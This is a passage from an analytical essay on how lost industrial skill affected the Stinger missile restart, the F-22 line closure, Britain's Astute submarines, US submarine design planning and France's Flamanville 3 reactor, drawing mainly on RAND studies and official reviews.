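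New designers still take a long time to train. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, says in the laboratory's 2026 magazine that it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. Designers gave MacKenzie and Spinardi almost exactly the same estimate about 35 years earlier, when computers were far less powerful. These are individual estimates and may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that faster codes have not removed the need for a long apprenticeship.

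TITANS has grown into a three-year course for 10 to 15 students, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. Los Alamos is adding online lessons and recorded lectures. The laboratory has also run an orientation course in nuclear weapons for its wider workforce since 2019, which 4,000 employees have attended. It has recorded more than 100 videos in eight years, and in many of them experts close to retirement explain how they worked and made decisions.

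This came too late for some of the knowledge from the testing era. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, says staff were too busy at the time to preserve what they knew. It passed "from one brain to another", and much of it is now gone. He urges current staff to write down why they do things as well as how. That is good advice because a successor who knows the reason for a decision can judge whether it still applies after materials or equipment have changed.

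The team developing the W93, a warhead for the Navy's submarines, is trying to follow this advice. Los Alamos describes the warhead as the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. The engineers record their design decisions as they make them, so that the next team will not have to reconstruct them. Each newcomer also works through project-specific materials. The laboratory estimates that this saves 55 hours of searching, which is useful but small compared with five to ten years of learning.

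The W93 probably does more for transactional knowledge than any archive, since its designers have to reach agreements that factories will eventually test. It also lets younger staff learn from components and experiments when their predictions are wrong. Those opportunities can be slow to come. In one troubled case, Los Alamos took eight years to carry out a single large experiment on mock warhead components, about as long as it takes to train a designer.

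## Restarting missile and fighter production

Unlike warhead designers, manufacturers that restart a production line soon find out what they can no longer do. In 2022 the United States suddenly needed more Stinger missiles, which it had not ordered for about 18 years, and the manufacturer brought back retired staff to teach the work. A decade earlier the Air Force had closed its F-22 fighter production line much more carefully, storing the tools and filming the workers in case anyone wanted to reopen it. The Air Force later estimated the cost of reopening the line and decided against doing so.

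### The Stinger order

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile. Within about two months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States had sent Ukraine more than 1,400 from its own stocks, according to Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon procurement, told a Senate hearing this was probably a quarter of the American supply.

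The Army ordered replacement Stingers from Raytheon in May 2022, and the Pentagon did not expect them until 2026. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* puts the order at 1,700 missiles. Inside Defense, relying on Raytheon's press release, gives 1,300 for $625 million, and its figure is more likely to be right for that contract. In June 2023 Wes Kremer, who ran Raytheon, said it would take about 30 months to produce the first missiles, largely because the company had to set up the factory and train its staff. That would mean late 2024 if he was counting from the order, or the end of 2025 if from the interview.

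Kremer also said that the Stinger had been "out of production for 20 years", but this was true only of missiles for the American forces. Raytheon was still building small numbers for a foreign customer, whom neither the company nor the press named. MilitaryLeak's *Raytheon Awarded $320 Million US Army Contract for Stinger Surface-to-Air Missile Production* (2021) describes a production contract that the Army signed seven months before the invasion, presumably for a foreign buyer. L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne's Stinger Propulsion Contract Will Support Raytheon's* (2024) says the rocket motor factory had also kept working for decades on foreign sales and on a programme to extend the life of the Army's old missiles.

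Some time after the May order, an Army spokesperson told Selinger that output would rise by half, to 60 missiles a month (*Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*). Raytheon must therefore have been making about 40 a month already, so it had not entirely forgotten how to build the missile. The Stinger was partly a restart and partly the expansion of a small line that had never closed.

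### What the retired workers could teach

Raytheon brought back retired engineers in their seventies to show new employees how to build the missile from blueprints from the Carter administration (1977 to 1981). Staff also took test equipment out of warehouses and, in Kremer's words, blew the spider webs off it. Skilled workers did much of the assembly by hand. Most of Raytheon's workforce had trained on newer missiles such as the Tomahawk.

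The drawings had survived, so the retirees must mainly have supplied what the drawings left out. Kremer did not describe their lessons, but they might have covered things a new assembler would need to know, such as how firmly to press a part into place or what a good joint looks like. Collins called this kind of knowledge ostensive, and people who had it could still be reached by telephone.

Raytheon already employed people who built Stingers for the foreign order, so it is less obvious why it needed retirees. The small production line may have kept too few skilled workers to teach a much larger workforce while also filling that order. Staff who had only worked on that line may also have been unfamiliar with the stored test equipment.

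The company was lucky with the timing. Someone aged 75 in 2023 would have been about 56 when the Pentagon last bought Stingers, probably near the height of their experience. If the demand had come ten years later, many of the same people would have been too old to help.

### Parts that nobody sells any more

The retirees could not help with the electronics. Raytheon's chief executive, Greg Hayes, said in April 2022 that suppliers no longer sold some of the components, so engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker, the part that finds the target. A year later, the engineers were still redesigning circuit cards.

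Discontinued parts can delay a restart even when no skill has been lost. Electronics manufacturers drop old products when too few customers want them, and the missile maker then has to find substitutes. RAND, a research institute that advises the Air Force, found in *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) that the F-22 programme had spent between $43 million and $175 million a year dealing with discontinued parts even while the line was running. A continuous programme spreads this cost over time, but after a production gap the manufacturer may face many years of it at once.

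The foreign Stinger order had allowed Raytheon to put off replacing obsolete components. The customer supplied many of these parts for its own missiles, so the line could keep running from a shrinking stock without anyone paying for replacements. When the American order arrived, Raytheon had skilled workers and a working design, but few parts.

One sensor in the seeker shows how long a replacement can take. A component inside it was no longer made, so engineers designed a new version that matched the original physically and functionally and had to pass a series of tests. The Army expected the first missiles with the new sensor in 2026 and planned to use up the old sensors in the meantime. On either reading of Kremer's 30 months, training would therefore have finished before those missiles arrived or at about the same time. The tests were worth waiting for because a substitute part, like the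 purer Fogbank, could have lacked something that nobody knew the product needed.

Contracts and money also slowed the work. L3Harris, which owns the motor maker, announced its contract for the replacement missiles in March 2024, 22 months after the Army's order. Lord blamed the government for not paying to maintain production capacity, and said that the Pentagon habitually cut munitions to fund other things. She told senators that no board of directors would approve spare capacity without steady orders. Lord had run Pentagon procurement herself, so she bore some responsibility for the system she was criticising.

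The public evidence suggests that lost skill was a fairly manageable part of the Stinger's production problems, because Raytheon knew whom to ask and could start teaching at once. Replacing the electronics required new engineering, which would have been necessary even if no skill had been lost.

### Why Raytheon kept building by hand

Kremer ruled out using machines to make up for a shortage of skilled workers, because Raytheon would "have to redesign the entire seeker in order to automate it", and the new design would then need a lengthy certification. Workers therefore built the missile as their predecessors had four decades earlier, including fitting the nose cone by hand.

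Keeping the old design and training people to build it makes sense for an urgent order. The old design was already proven, and training people in an old craft was quicker than establishing the same confidence in a new design before any missiles could ship. But Raytheon was already redesigning parts of the seeker and testing the results, so the line between replacing a component and redesigning the seeker was partly a judgement about how much delay the Army would accept.

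The craft may lapse again, because the Army is looking for a successor to the Stinger, and Lockheed Martin's *A Milestone Demonstration for the Army's Short-Range Air Defense Future* advertises its candidate as needing very little hand work. If that proves true, the next restart will depend less on finding retired workers and more on whether the machines, their software and their suppliers are still available.

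It is not publicly clear how many replacement Stingers the Army had received by late 2026. The original contract was due to finish on 30 June. A week later, dpa-AFX's *RTX's Raytheon Teams Up With European Firms To Boost Stinger Missile Production* (2026) reported that Raytheon was working with European companies to double production. A newer Army contract, worth $578 million, runs until 2031, according to Polygon Journal's *U.S. Army Places new Order for Stinger Missiles*. Raytheon and its customers evidently expect production to continue, but these plans do not show that the first order arrived on time.

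### Closing the F-22 line carefully

The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin built with Boeing, using engines from Pratt & Whitney. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that production would stop at 187 aircraft. Some members of Congress hoped to build more one day, so Congress told the Air Force to plan for storing the production tools.

RAND assessed the options for keeping the F-22's production tools in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011). The programme had about 39,700 specialised tools, from small hand tools to huge frames that hold parts of the aircraft in line. The Air Force needed about 29,900 of them anyway to repair its fleet. Keeping the other 9,800 would cost an extra $17 million, plus about $150,000 a year for storage. Those tools had cost $194 million, so keeping them was worthwhile if there was a one-in-ten chance of needing to buy them again. They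 might also help to repair a badly damaged aircraft.

The Air Force kept the production tools, and Lockheed packed more than 30,000 of them into containers for storage at an Army depot in the dry high desert of California (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2011). Workers put each tool away as soon as they had used it for the last time.

Lockheed also tried to record how people did the work. Its "smartbooks" contained work instructions, the workers' own shortcuts and videos that staff made of complicated procedures as they carried them out for the last time. This was far more than the makers of Fogbank had left behind. The videos could show movements that a drawing cannot, but it would still take a person, such as a retired Stinger engineer, to watch learners and notice their mistakes.

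RAND called the value of the smartbooks largely an open question and assumed in its estimates that they would save nothing. It had already warned in its 2010 study that stored production data are of little use without people who remember the work, unless somebody keeps the data up to date. It also warned that tools left in place under covers can make a capability appear to exist after the people who used them have gone.

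### RAND's estimate of a restart

RAND calculated in 2011 that 75 more aircraft would have cost $13.8 billion without a break in production, and $17.8 billion, or 29% more, if the line closed completely and restarted a few years later. The increase in the 2010 study is 40%, but that includes inflation. The study's constant-dollar figures give an increase of 31%.

Only $307 million of the extra $4 billion was for getting the factories ready. This included $74 million for unpacking and aligning the tools and $70 million for hiring and training, assuming that nine in ten of about 3,200 workers would be new and need 20 days' training each. Most of the rest was needed because workers and suppliers would be out of practice. RAND expected workers to take longer over each aircraft for years after their training ended, and suppliers to charge more.

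To estimate this loss, RAND looked at seven earlier programmes that had stopped and restarted. For each, it used the original learning curve to find which earlier unit had taken as much labour as the first unit after the gap. If a factory had built 100 aircraft and the first one after the gap took as much labour as the original eighth, RAND counted 8% of the experience as retained. The average for manual work was 13.6%, but programmes ranged from under 1% to 38%. At the average, the first aircraft from a restarted F-22 line would take about as much manual work as the original 25th.

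An earlier RAND study of such programmes found no clear link between the length of the gap and the cost of building each unit afterwards. The study covered only about a dozen cases, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the finding fits the idea that a factory loses most of its skill when the workforce first disperses. If so, records are most valuable when a company makes them before the lay-offs, as Lockheed did.

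We cannot tell from RAND's model how much the smartbooks might have saved. When RAND assumed that workers retained more skill, the first five aircraft were about a quarter cheaper than in its pessimistic case, but the total cost of all 75 was almost identical. In the few programmes on which the model is based, factories that retained more skill also improved more slowly afterwards. The model assumes this pattern continues, so the factory that retained more skill eventually builds the more expensive aircraft, which is hard to believe. In 2011 RAND acknowledged that the true cost could differ by several billion dollars depending on how much learning survived.

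### The Air Force's ten-billion-dollar bill

Congress later asked what it would take to build 194 more F-22s, and the Air Force reported back in June 2017. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, published the assessment after obtaining it under freedom of information law. It put the start-up cost at $9.9 billion over five years, before the Air Force had bought a single aircraft:

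| Start-up item | Cost in 2016 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.77 billion | 58% |
| Additional government costs | $1.50 billion | 15% |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | $1.22 billion | 12% |
| Other restart costs | $1.16 billion | 12% |
| Refurbishing the stored tools | $0.23 billion | 2% |

The aircraft themselves would cost between $206 million and $216 million each, bringing the whole programme to about $50 billion. The storage effort had kept about 95% of the tooling available, but the factories were gone or busy with other aircraft, including the newer F-35.

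The largest item covered the radar, the engine, the aircraft's software, and an allowance for a fourth system that might need replacing. The radar and engine were no longer in production. RAND's $307 million had included nothing comparable. In 2011 RAND had considered the electronics fairly safe, because many of their makers would continue to supply spares and upgrades and would also work on the F-35. That was a reasonable prediction about whether the makers would keep their skills, but a company can keep excellent radar engineers and still stop making a particular radar, and the engineers then have to design a new one.

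The Air Force's figure may have been too high. Rogoway and Trevithick found the start-up cost oddly large and thought the Air Force had probably reached its conclusion in advance. The Air Force worried repeatedly that a restart would take money from the F-35, yet did not examine whether the F-35's parts and suppliers could make a restart cheaper. Replacing obsolete parts had cost an average of $95 million a year while the F-22 was in production. Five more years at that rate would have cost less than $500 million, so ordinary obsolescence does not explain the $5.8 billion estimate for redesign. But even if the true redesign cost was half that estimate, it would still be the largest item in the table.

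Besides raising the cost, the assessment argued that more F-22s would not meet future needs, and recommended work on a newer kind of fighter instead. A restart would have taken at least five years, so the first aircraft would have arrived late for the threats they were meant to counter. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said there were no plans to go ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

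### What the records could have saved

Nobody has used the F-22's records to build another aircraft, so their value is untested. Of the two cases, only the Stinger involved newcomers learning the old work, and they learned it from veterans as well as from blueprints. Nobody has published a comparison with how long they would have taken using the blueprints alone.

Good records would be most likely to save money in the first years after a restart, when work is slow and expensive. By RAND's estimates, lost practice would cost roughly $3 billion for 75 aircraft, so videos that prevented even a tenth of that would have saved about $300 million. That is a good return if somebody restarts the line, and keeping the tools was also an inexpensive precaution.

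Suppliers are harder to preserve. The F-22's main contractors had nearly 1,000 suppliers, and told RAND that about a fifth of them had at least an even chance of being unavailable after a two-year production gap. This is a second-hand judgement, because the contractors would not let RAND question the suppliers directly. The contractors expected very few suppliers to go out of business, but worried more that they would lose skilled staff or use their processes and equipment for other work.

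One plant that welded parts of the airframe had no other customer, and its owner estimated that restoring and requalifying the work would take four to five years. The only American reactor with room to inspect one large casting was also at risk of closing. Even if Lockheed filmed every worker on its own floor, it could find ten years later that nobody was able to weld or inspect a part it had always bought from a supplier. The government could have kept such firms going only by continuing to order from them, as the foreign Stinger customer did with Raytheon, and that costs much more than storing a container in the desert.

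## Submarine design after a long gap

Keeping suppliers in business and designers employed between orders is expensive. Britain did not keep its submarine design team together after it designed the Vanguard class, which carries its nuclear missiles. The first boat of its next class, the nuclear-powered Astute attack submarines, came years late and far over budget. The fullest account is RAND's 2011 study for the Ministry of Defence, which included interviews with managers from the ministry and the shipyard.

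The shipyard had lost many of the people who knew how to design and build a submarine, and the ministry had lost many of those who knew what to ask for and could tell whether the work was going well.

### The gap at Barrow

A single yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, built most of Britain's nuclear submarines. In the three decades after the first, it built almost all of the 26 boats in five further classes, which followed one another closely. During the 1980s the Ministry of Defence planned an ambitious successor to its attack submarines, but dropped it when the Cold War ended and started again with a cheaper development of the existing Trafalgar class. RAND estimates that this change delayed the start of a new design by about a decade.

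The gap was longer for the designers than for the builders. Barrow laid the keel of the last Vanguard in February 1993 and of the first Astute in January 2001, so its builders went eight years without starting a submarine. According to RAND, almost 20 years had passed since the Vanguard's design when the Astute contract was signed in 1997. That figure must count from the beginning of the design work, since the government chose the Vanguard's missiles only in 1980.

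Employment at Barrow fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers also retired or changed careers. The yard built surface ships in the meantime, which kept some people employed but gave them little practice at fitting equipment into a crowded hull that must withstand deep water. When work on the Astute finally began, the remaining designers had to divide their time between it, an oil tanker for the navy and two amphibious ships.

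Suppliers had dispersed too. Planners expected to reuse equipment from older classes, leaving only four of the Astute's 13 major systems to be new. But ten ended up new or extensively modified, partly because much of the old equipment was no longer available.

### The ministry hands over the work

Until the Vanguard, the ministry did much of the design itself. Its engineers drew up the early plans, bought the reactor and most of the other equipment, and left the details to the yard. About 50 of its staff worked at Barrow, where they checked construction and could approve small changes.

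In the 1990s the government wanted a smaller state, and officials believed that the yard had made excessive profits on the Vanguard. The ministry therefore decided to give a private contractor design authority, meaning responsibility for specifying the design and controlling changes to it. Officials called their new role "eyes on, hands off". They cut their staff at Barrow from 50 to four, and the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, the ministry's body of ship designers, stopped recruiting. The ministry assumed that its specialists would move to industry along with the work, but many retired or changed careers.

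The contract went to GEC-Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine. It beat VSEL, which owned the Barrow yard and had offered a more expensive and more cautious design. GEC-Marconi bought the yard during the competition, but had to keep the two bidding teams apart until it signed the contract. When the yard's staff saw the winning bid, they realised that their new colleagues had not understood how difficult the job would be. GEC-Marconi then based its design team at Farnborough, near London, and did not bring in the Barrow designers who had worked on the Vanguard, so some of the skill that Britain still had went unused.

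### What the customer could no longer judge

RAND argues that the ministry was ceasing to be an "intelligent customer", and cites the price as part of its evidence. The ministry considered GEC-Marconi's bid too high, although it was lower than VSEL's, and bargained it down to £2.4 billion. The allowance for unexpected problems shrank from £451 million to £133 million, about 5% of the price, although 10% to 15% is normal for a complex project. Some of RAND's interviewees thought officials should have recognised that the price was "too good to be true".

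This was poor judgement, but forgetting does not explain it very well, because the ministry appears to have had the knowledge it needed and acted against it. It still had experts, and had based its own estimate on their advice and the Vanguard's costs. It then signed a contract for less than that estimate, with an election approaching and amid fears that the next government might cancel the programme.

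The requirements are also ambiguous evidence. The contract contained 15 broad requirements, such as speed, and about 13,000 detailed ones. Some specified particular fasteners, and some conflicted with each other. Ministry engineers tried to spell everything out because the contract could not favour VSEL but still had to ensure that a newcomer would build a safe submarine. RAND thinks technical specialists had too much influence in some areas, while the people who would build, operate and maintain the boats had too little. The ministry later cut the list to about 3,000 requirements.

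The years after the signing provide stronger evidence. The ministry paid GEC-Marconi according to measures such as how much pipe and cable the yard had installed, so the yard installed them before the designers had finished and later had to rip some of it out. Neither side had a complete schedule or a working system for measuring progress. It emerged only in August 2002, more than five years into the contract, that the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. Planning for tests of the finished submarine also began about five years late, because the ministry had closed or shrunk the organisations that used to do it.

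More experts might not have prevented this. RAND is unsure what the ministry could have done with an earlier warning, since it had given away design authority and feared having to pay for any change it ordered. Still, it is unlikely that four people at the yard could have given it that warning.

The ministry's loss has more to do with strategy than the yard's does. A customer that chooses a contractor, a price and a schedule needs strategic competence, the ability to choose feasible aims and plans. British officials had maintained theirs by doing much of the design work and closely watching the rest. Soon after giving up that work, they struggled to tell whether their plan was succeeding.

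### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry arranged for help from Electric Boat, the American company that had designed the US Navy's new Virginia class. About 100 of its experienced designers and managers worked on the Astute, around a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They adapted the design software, produced detailed drawings and helped draw up a proper schedule. One of them later took charge of the Astute project at Barrow.

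The software had been a large part of the trouble. The ministry and GEC-Marconi had both assumed that designing in three dimensions on a computer would save many hours of work, but the general-purpose program needed extensive changes before it could be used for a submarine, and few British designers had experience with such tools. The finished drawings then confused Barrow's craftsmen, who were used to sparse drawings and to deciding from experience how to build what was shown. The new drawings set out the steps in detail.

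Electric Boat also taught Barrow to stand hull sections on end and fit equipment into them before joining them together. Barrow's workers had traditionally used pipes no longer than two metres, the most one person could carry down into the boat, so they had to make many welds.

Much of this was new to Barrow, so the Americans were doing more than restoring a lost skill. Electric Boat had been improving its methods while the British yard was building few submarines. A company that stops work forgets some of what it knew and also misses what it would have learned by carrying on.

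The rescue coincided with a new contract, more money and closer supervision, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to the Americans. In December 2003 the ministry added about £430 million to the contract, and BAE Systems, which now owned the yard, agreed to absorb about £250 million. The ministry added another £580 million in 2007. By 2009, according to National Audit Office figures that RAND cites, the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original price, and the first boat was 57 months late. The navy commissioned it in August 2010. By then the ministry had more than 30 people at Barrow and had taken back design authority for the fourth and later boats.

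### How much of the overrun was lost skill

The low original price accounts for part of the 53% overrun. Negotiators had removed £318 million from the contingency, which equals almost a quarter of the overrun. Inflation was also higher than the contract assumed, and the yard won less surface ship work than expected, so the Astute had to cover more of its overheads.

A comparison with American submarines also suggests caution. In a 2007 study for the US Navy, RAND compared how far four design programmes had exceeded their plans:

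| Class | Growth in design cost | Growth in design schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | 42% | 45% |
| Seawolf (US) | 212% | 107% |
| Virginia (US) | 12% | 12% |
| Astute (UK) | 112% | 84% |

The Seawolf did worse than the Astute even though American designers had been working on submarines without a break, so a design can evidently go badly wrong without a gap. The Seawolf was technically very ambitious, and the Navy had split its design between two competing yards. Electric Boat reorganised the whole design process for the Virginia but still stayed close to its plan, so new methods need not cause a disaster if an experienced team introduces them.

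Lost skill probably harmed the Astute mainly by making other mistakes worse. An experienced contractor would have been more likely to see that the software needed years of preparation, and an experienced customer at the yard would have been more likely to notice that construction was starting with very few finished drawings. But the low price and the loss of design authority were choices, and they would have caused trouble even if nobody had retired. RAND criticises the ministry for failing to anticipate the effects of the gap and to include the cost of rebuilding skills in its estimates, but it does not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any cost.

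RAND's interviewees had some reason to agree, since it is easier for current managers to blame decisions their predecessors made in the 1990s. But the dates and staff numbers do not depend on the interviewees' opinions.

### Keeping a team or rebuilding it

By 2005 the US Navy also faced a gap in submarine design. Work on the Virginia design was ending, and work on the next new class, a missile submarine to replace the Ohio, was not due to start until about 2014. The Navy asked RAND whether to keep some designers employed in the meantime. RAND had just examined the same problem in Britain. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) recommended keeping a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through slack periods.

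RAND modelled the workforce at each of the two American yards that design nuclear submarines, Electric Boat and Newport News. It assumed that the new submarine would take 35 million hours to design over 15 years, about the same as the Virginia. The model tracks, in three-month steps, how people join, gain experience, resign and retire. Recruits work more slowly than veterans and take up some of the veterans' time. If the team cannot finish a quarter's planned work, the remainder carries over and the design falls behind. RAND ran the model with different numbers of people kept on during the gap to find which number cost the least.

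| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the team disperses | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Cheapest number to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost, including the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Cost of the new design if the team disperses | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping the core | 10% | 36% |

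The yards differ mainly because of their other work, since a yard with plenty of related projects gains less from paying people to wait. Electric Boat expected to have at least 400 designers and engineers busy on existing projects throughout the gap. Newport News was designing an aircraft carrier, but that work would end around 2015 and leave it with fewer people to rebuild from.

### The assumptions behind the savings

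The saving from keeping a core of the team at Electric Boat depends on how much a delay costs. Based on the four programmes in the earlier table, RAND assumed that every 1% added to the schedule adds 1% to the design cost, so a three-year delay to a 15-year design adds 20%. Without that penalty, the cost of dispersing Electric Boat's team would fall from $3.9 billion to about $3.25 billion, which is less than the $3.5 billion cost of keeping a core. At Newport News, the cost of dispersing the team would fall from $5.8 billion to about $4 billion, and keeping a core would still be slightly cheaper.

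The assumption is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on only four programmes, and a difficult design can both raise the cost and lengthen the schedule. In that case, preventing a delay with more staff might save less than the rule implies.

The model also assumes that designers keep their skills while they wait, which is true only if they have suitable work. RAND suggested upgrades to the Virginia, designs that nobody would build, other kinds of ship, or projects with allies, but doubted that even a combination of these would preserve skills as well as designing a new submarine would. The model leaves out the designers who support submarines in service or under construction, although they could help to train recruits. Both yards said that people who spent more than a year on such work began to lose their proficiency at new design. The yards supplied the figures for pay, hiring and productivity,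 and they stood to receive the money for any core team. RAND checked the figures against those of other shipyards.

Some of the model's omissions bias it towards letting the team go. It does not count the cost of tearing out work when construction begins before the drawings are ready, as happened at Barrow. It also leaves out the risk that good engineers will avoid an industry with an uncertain future, or that a yard will give up submarine design altogether.

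RAND's estimate of the best size for the core ranged from 650 to 1,000 people at Electric Boat and from 750 to 1,300 at Newport News, depending on how fast people left, how fast the yard could hire and how productive its workers were. These estimates are better evidence for keeping a substantial team than for any exact number. The start date made little difference to the best size, but each year of delay added about $100 million to the cost of keeping the core at Electric Boat and about $150 million at Newport News.

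### Slower design and the Navy's own engineers

RAND instead preferred to start the new submarine in 2009 and design it over 20 years rather than 15. The yard would need about half as many people at the busiest point, and nearly all of them would be doing real design work during what would otherwise have been the gap. RAND put the cost at about $2.9 billion at either yard, 17% less than the cheapest 15-year plan at Electric Boat and 22% less at Newport News.

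This assumes that a slower design takes no more hours in total. Over 20 years the Navy would have more chances to change its mind, electronics would go out of date more often, and managers would need paying for longer. Still, the design workload at Electric Boat could grow by roughly a fifth before the 20-year plan lost its advantage over the 15-year one.

The study also considered the customer, the Navy, whose central ship design office had shrunk to a fifth of its Cold War size. Much of the office's work had moved to research centres that depended on money from individual programmes. At the most exposed of these, the Carderock Division in Maryland, a full submarine design needed 349 people. Carderock's specialists thought that 170 could preserve the essential knowledge, but keeping them would cost an extra $30 million to $35 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of the yards'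 core teams, and losing such people can be expensive for a customer, as the Astute shows.

Staff at the Navy's central office would probably keep their jobs during a gap because they also looked after existing submarines. RAND expected them to lose practice at fitting all the parts of a new submarine together, and expected younger engineers to miss the experience they would need to lead the next design. Warhead designers similarly had less chance to practise bargaining between specialties after 1992.

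The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) published an article urging navies to document lessons, good and bad, and the circumstances in which people learned them. Such records would help a new manager avoid paying for pipe before the drawings are finished. They would have helped less with the Astute's price, because the ministry already had a better estimate and chose to ignore it.

### The submarines that followed

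The American gap was shorter than the Navy had planned. Work on the Ohio's replacement, now called the Columbia class, had begun by 2010, with the first boat due in 2027. The United States and Britain designed a common missile compartment for the Columbia and Britain's Dreadnought class, which gave designers in both countries work in the meantime. The shipyard at Barrow laid the keel of the first Dreadnought in March 2025.

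An earlier start did not keep the Columbia on schedule. In April 2024 the US Navy announced that the first boat was running 12 to 16 months late, and blamed late delivery of the bow section and the turbine generators, among other things. A core of submarine designers could have done little about either delay, because both arose in the factories making the parts.

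## Building reactors again in France

Faults in suppliers' factories also delayed Flamanville 3, the first reactor France had started building in 16 years. The country had earlier built 58 reactors in about three decades. EDF, the national electricity company, poured the first concrete in Normandy in December 2007 and planned to have the reactor running by June 2012. The reactor first reached full power in December 2025.

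*La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, wrote it at the request of EDF's chief executive, drawing on internal documents and about 70 interviews. He found a general loss of skills across the French nuclear industry, but also unrealistic estimates, an unfinished design, poor project direction and bad relations with suppliers. He did not try to rank these causes.

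### A reactor meant to restore skills

When EDF decided to build a new reactor, it already had more nuclear capacity than it could use, but its oldest reactors would start reaching the end of their expected 40-year lifetime in about 2020. It wanted to build one reactor early to test the new design and maintain the industry's skills before it had to order a series. In November 2005 the head of its nuclear engineering department told a public meeting that the point of starting early was "to bring the industrial system back with the capacity and competence". Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical study of the French programme, quotes this remark and adds that EDF accepted the reactor might lose money for some years.

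EDF had therefore seen the danger and had some time left. On the even-age calculation given earlier, 73% of staff should still have had first-hand experience of construction in 2007, eight years after work ended on the last reactor. But EDF had hired many of its people in one burst, and Global Chance reports that about 40% of EDF's reactor staff were due to retire by 2015. Many veterans would be leaving just as EDF needed them to build the new reactor. Folz also blames disuse, because the people who stayed had spent years maintaining reactors instead of building them.

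The French project was meant to give the industry practice, but competition with its main supplier, Areva, made EDF hurry. The design, the EPR, was a pressurised water reactor that combined the latest French and German models. In December 2003 Areva, which manufactured it, and the German company Siemens won an order to build one at Olkiluoto in Finland, promising a complete plant in 48 months for €3 billion. EDF feared that the Finnish regulator's demands would settle the details of the design, and that offers of complete plants would spoil its own plans to sell reactors abroad. In June 2004 its board decided to start preparing a French EPR without further delay.

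### The estimate

In 2006 EDF expected to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 54 months. By EDF's own accounts the cost eventually reached €13.2 billion, and the French Court of Auditors put it at €23.7 billion including financing, according to European Business Magazine. These figures use different price years, so the increase in real terms is somewhat smaller.

The 54-month schedule had no basis in EDF's experience. Paluel 1, the first reactor of an earlier series, entered service 100 months after first concrete. In the last series before the gap, Chooz B1 took 142 months to reach fuel loading and Civaux 2 took 98. Flamanville 3 received permission to load fuel in May 2024, after 197 months. That was about 150 months later than the original plan implied, but 55 months slower than Chooz B1 and 99 months slower than Civaux 2. Chooz B1 is a lenient standard, because EDF had spare capacity in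 the 1990s and little reason to hurry. Either way, a good part of the delay comes from comparing Flamanville 3 with a schedule that France had not met on the projects Folz cites, even when its builders were in practice.

The price estimate was also poorly founded. It was almost the same as EDF's 2003 estimate for one EPR in a series of six, although a single reactor, and the first of its kind in France, should have cost more. EDF also underestimated how much larger and more complicated the EPR was than its predecessors. The EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete as the previous French design and had four independent sets of safety systems instead of two.

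EDF later sorted the cost increase up to 2015 into four categories. The last column below combines its figures, weighting them by the rise of roughly €5.5 billion in contracts and €1.65 billion in engineering:

| Reason for the increase | Contracts | Engineering | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| More materials and added work | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| New regulatory demands | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
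| Mishaps and the difficulties of a first reactor | 38% | 9% | 31% |

Folz warns that the categories are imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Lost skill is not a separate category and could have contributed to any of the four. It probably did the most harm through mishaps and delay, which together make up about half the increase. The extra materials were mainly needed because the original estimates were too low, since a reactor this size would have required the concrete and pipes however skilled its builders were.

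### Bad welds and a doubtful vessel

The faults began with the foundations. The concrete cracked, and inspectors found too late that workers had left out some of the steel ties in the reinforcement. In 2012 EDF discovered many defects in the welds of the brackets that carry the main crane inside the reactor building. Inspectors had already passed these welds. Another company had to make brackets of a different design, which delayed the work by more than a year.

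Welders had trouble even with the crane brackets, which needed only conventional welding. They also had trouble with the reactor's cooling circuit, the steel lining of the building and the pipes that carry steam to the turbine. Folz blames a lack of competence among the contractors and a shortage of qualified welders. According to Nuclear Engineering International, finance minister Bruno Le Maire said that foreign subcontractors had to do most of the welding.

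Eight welds caused a particularly long delay. They joined steam pipes at the points where the pipes pass through the walls of the reactor building. EDF's safety case assumed that these pipes would never break, so the welds had to meet an exceptionally high standard, and they fell short of it. EDF first tried to show that the welds were good enough, then offered to repair them after the reactor had started, but the regulator refused both proposals. Repairs to the steam pipework lasted from August 2020 to May 2023, according to Framatome's *Flamanville 3 is France's first generation III+ EPR*.

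The lid of the reactor's pressure vessel had two problems. A forge at Le Creusot made the steel dome in 2006, and Areva's Saint-Marcel plant welded fittings into it. In 2010 Areva found defects in 80% of those welds, and repairs took until 2015. Folz singles out Saint-Marcel as a factory where a long shortage of work had badly damaged the staff's know-how. In late 2014, when the vessel was already inside the building, tests on a similar dome showed that parts of the steel contained too much carbon, which can make it more brittle. After about 1,700 further tests and measurements on spare domes, the regulator accepted the lid for temporary use.

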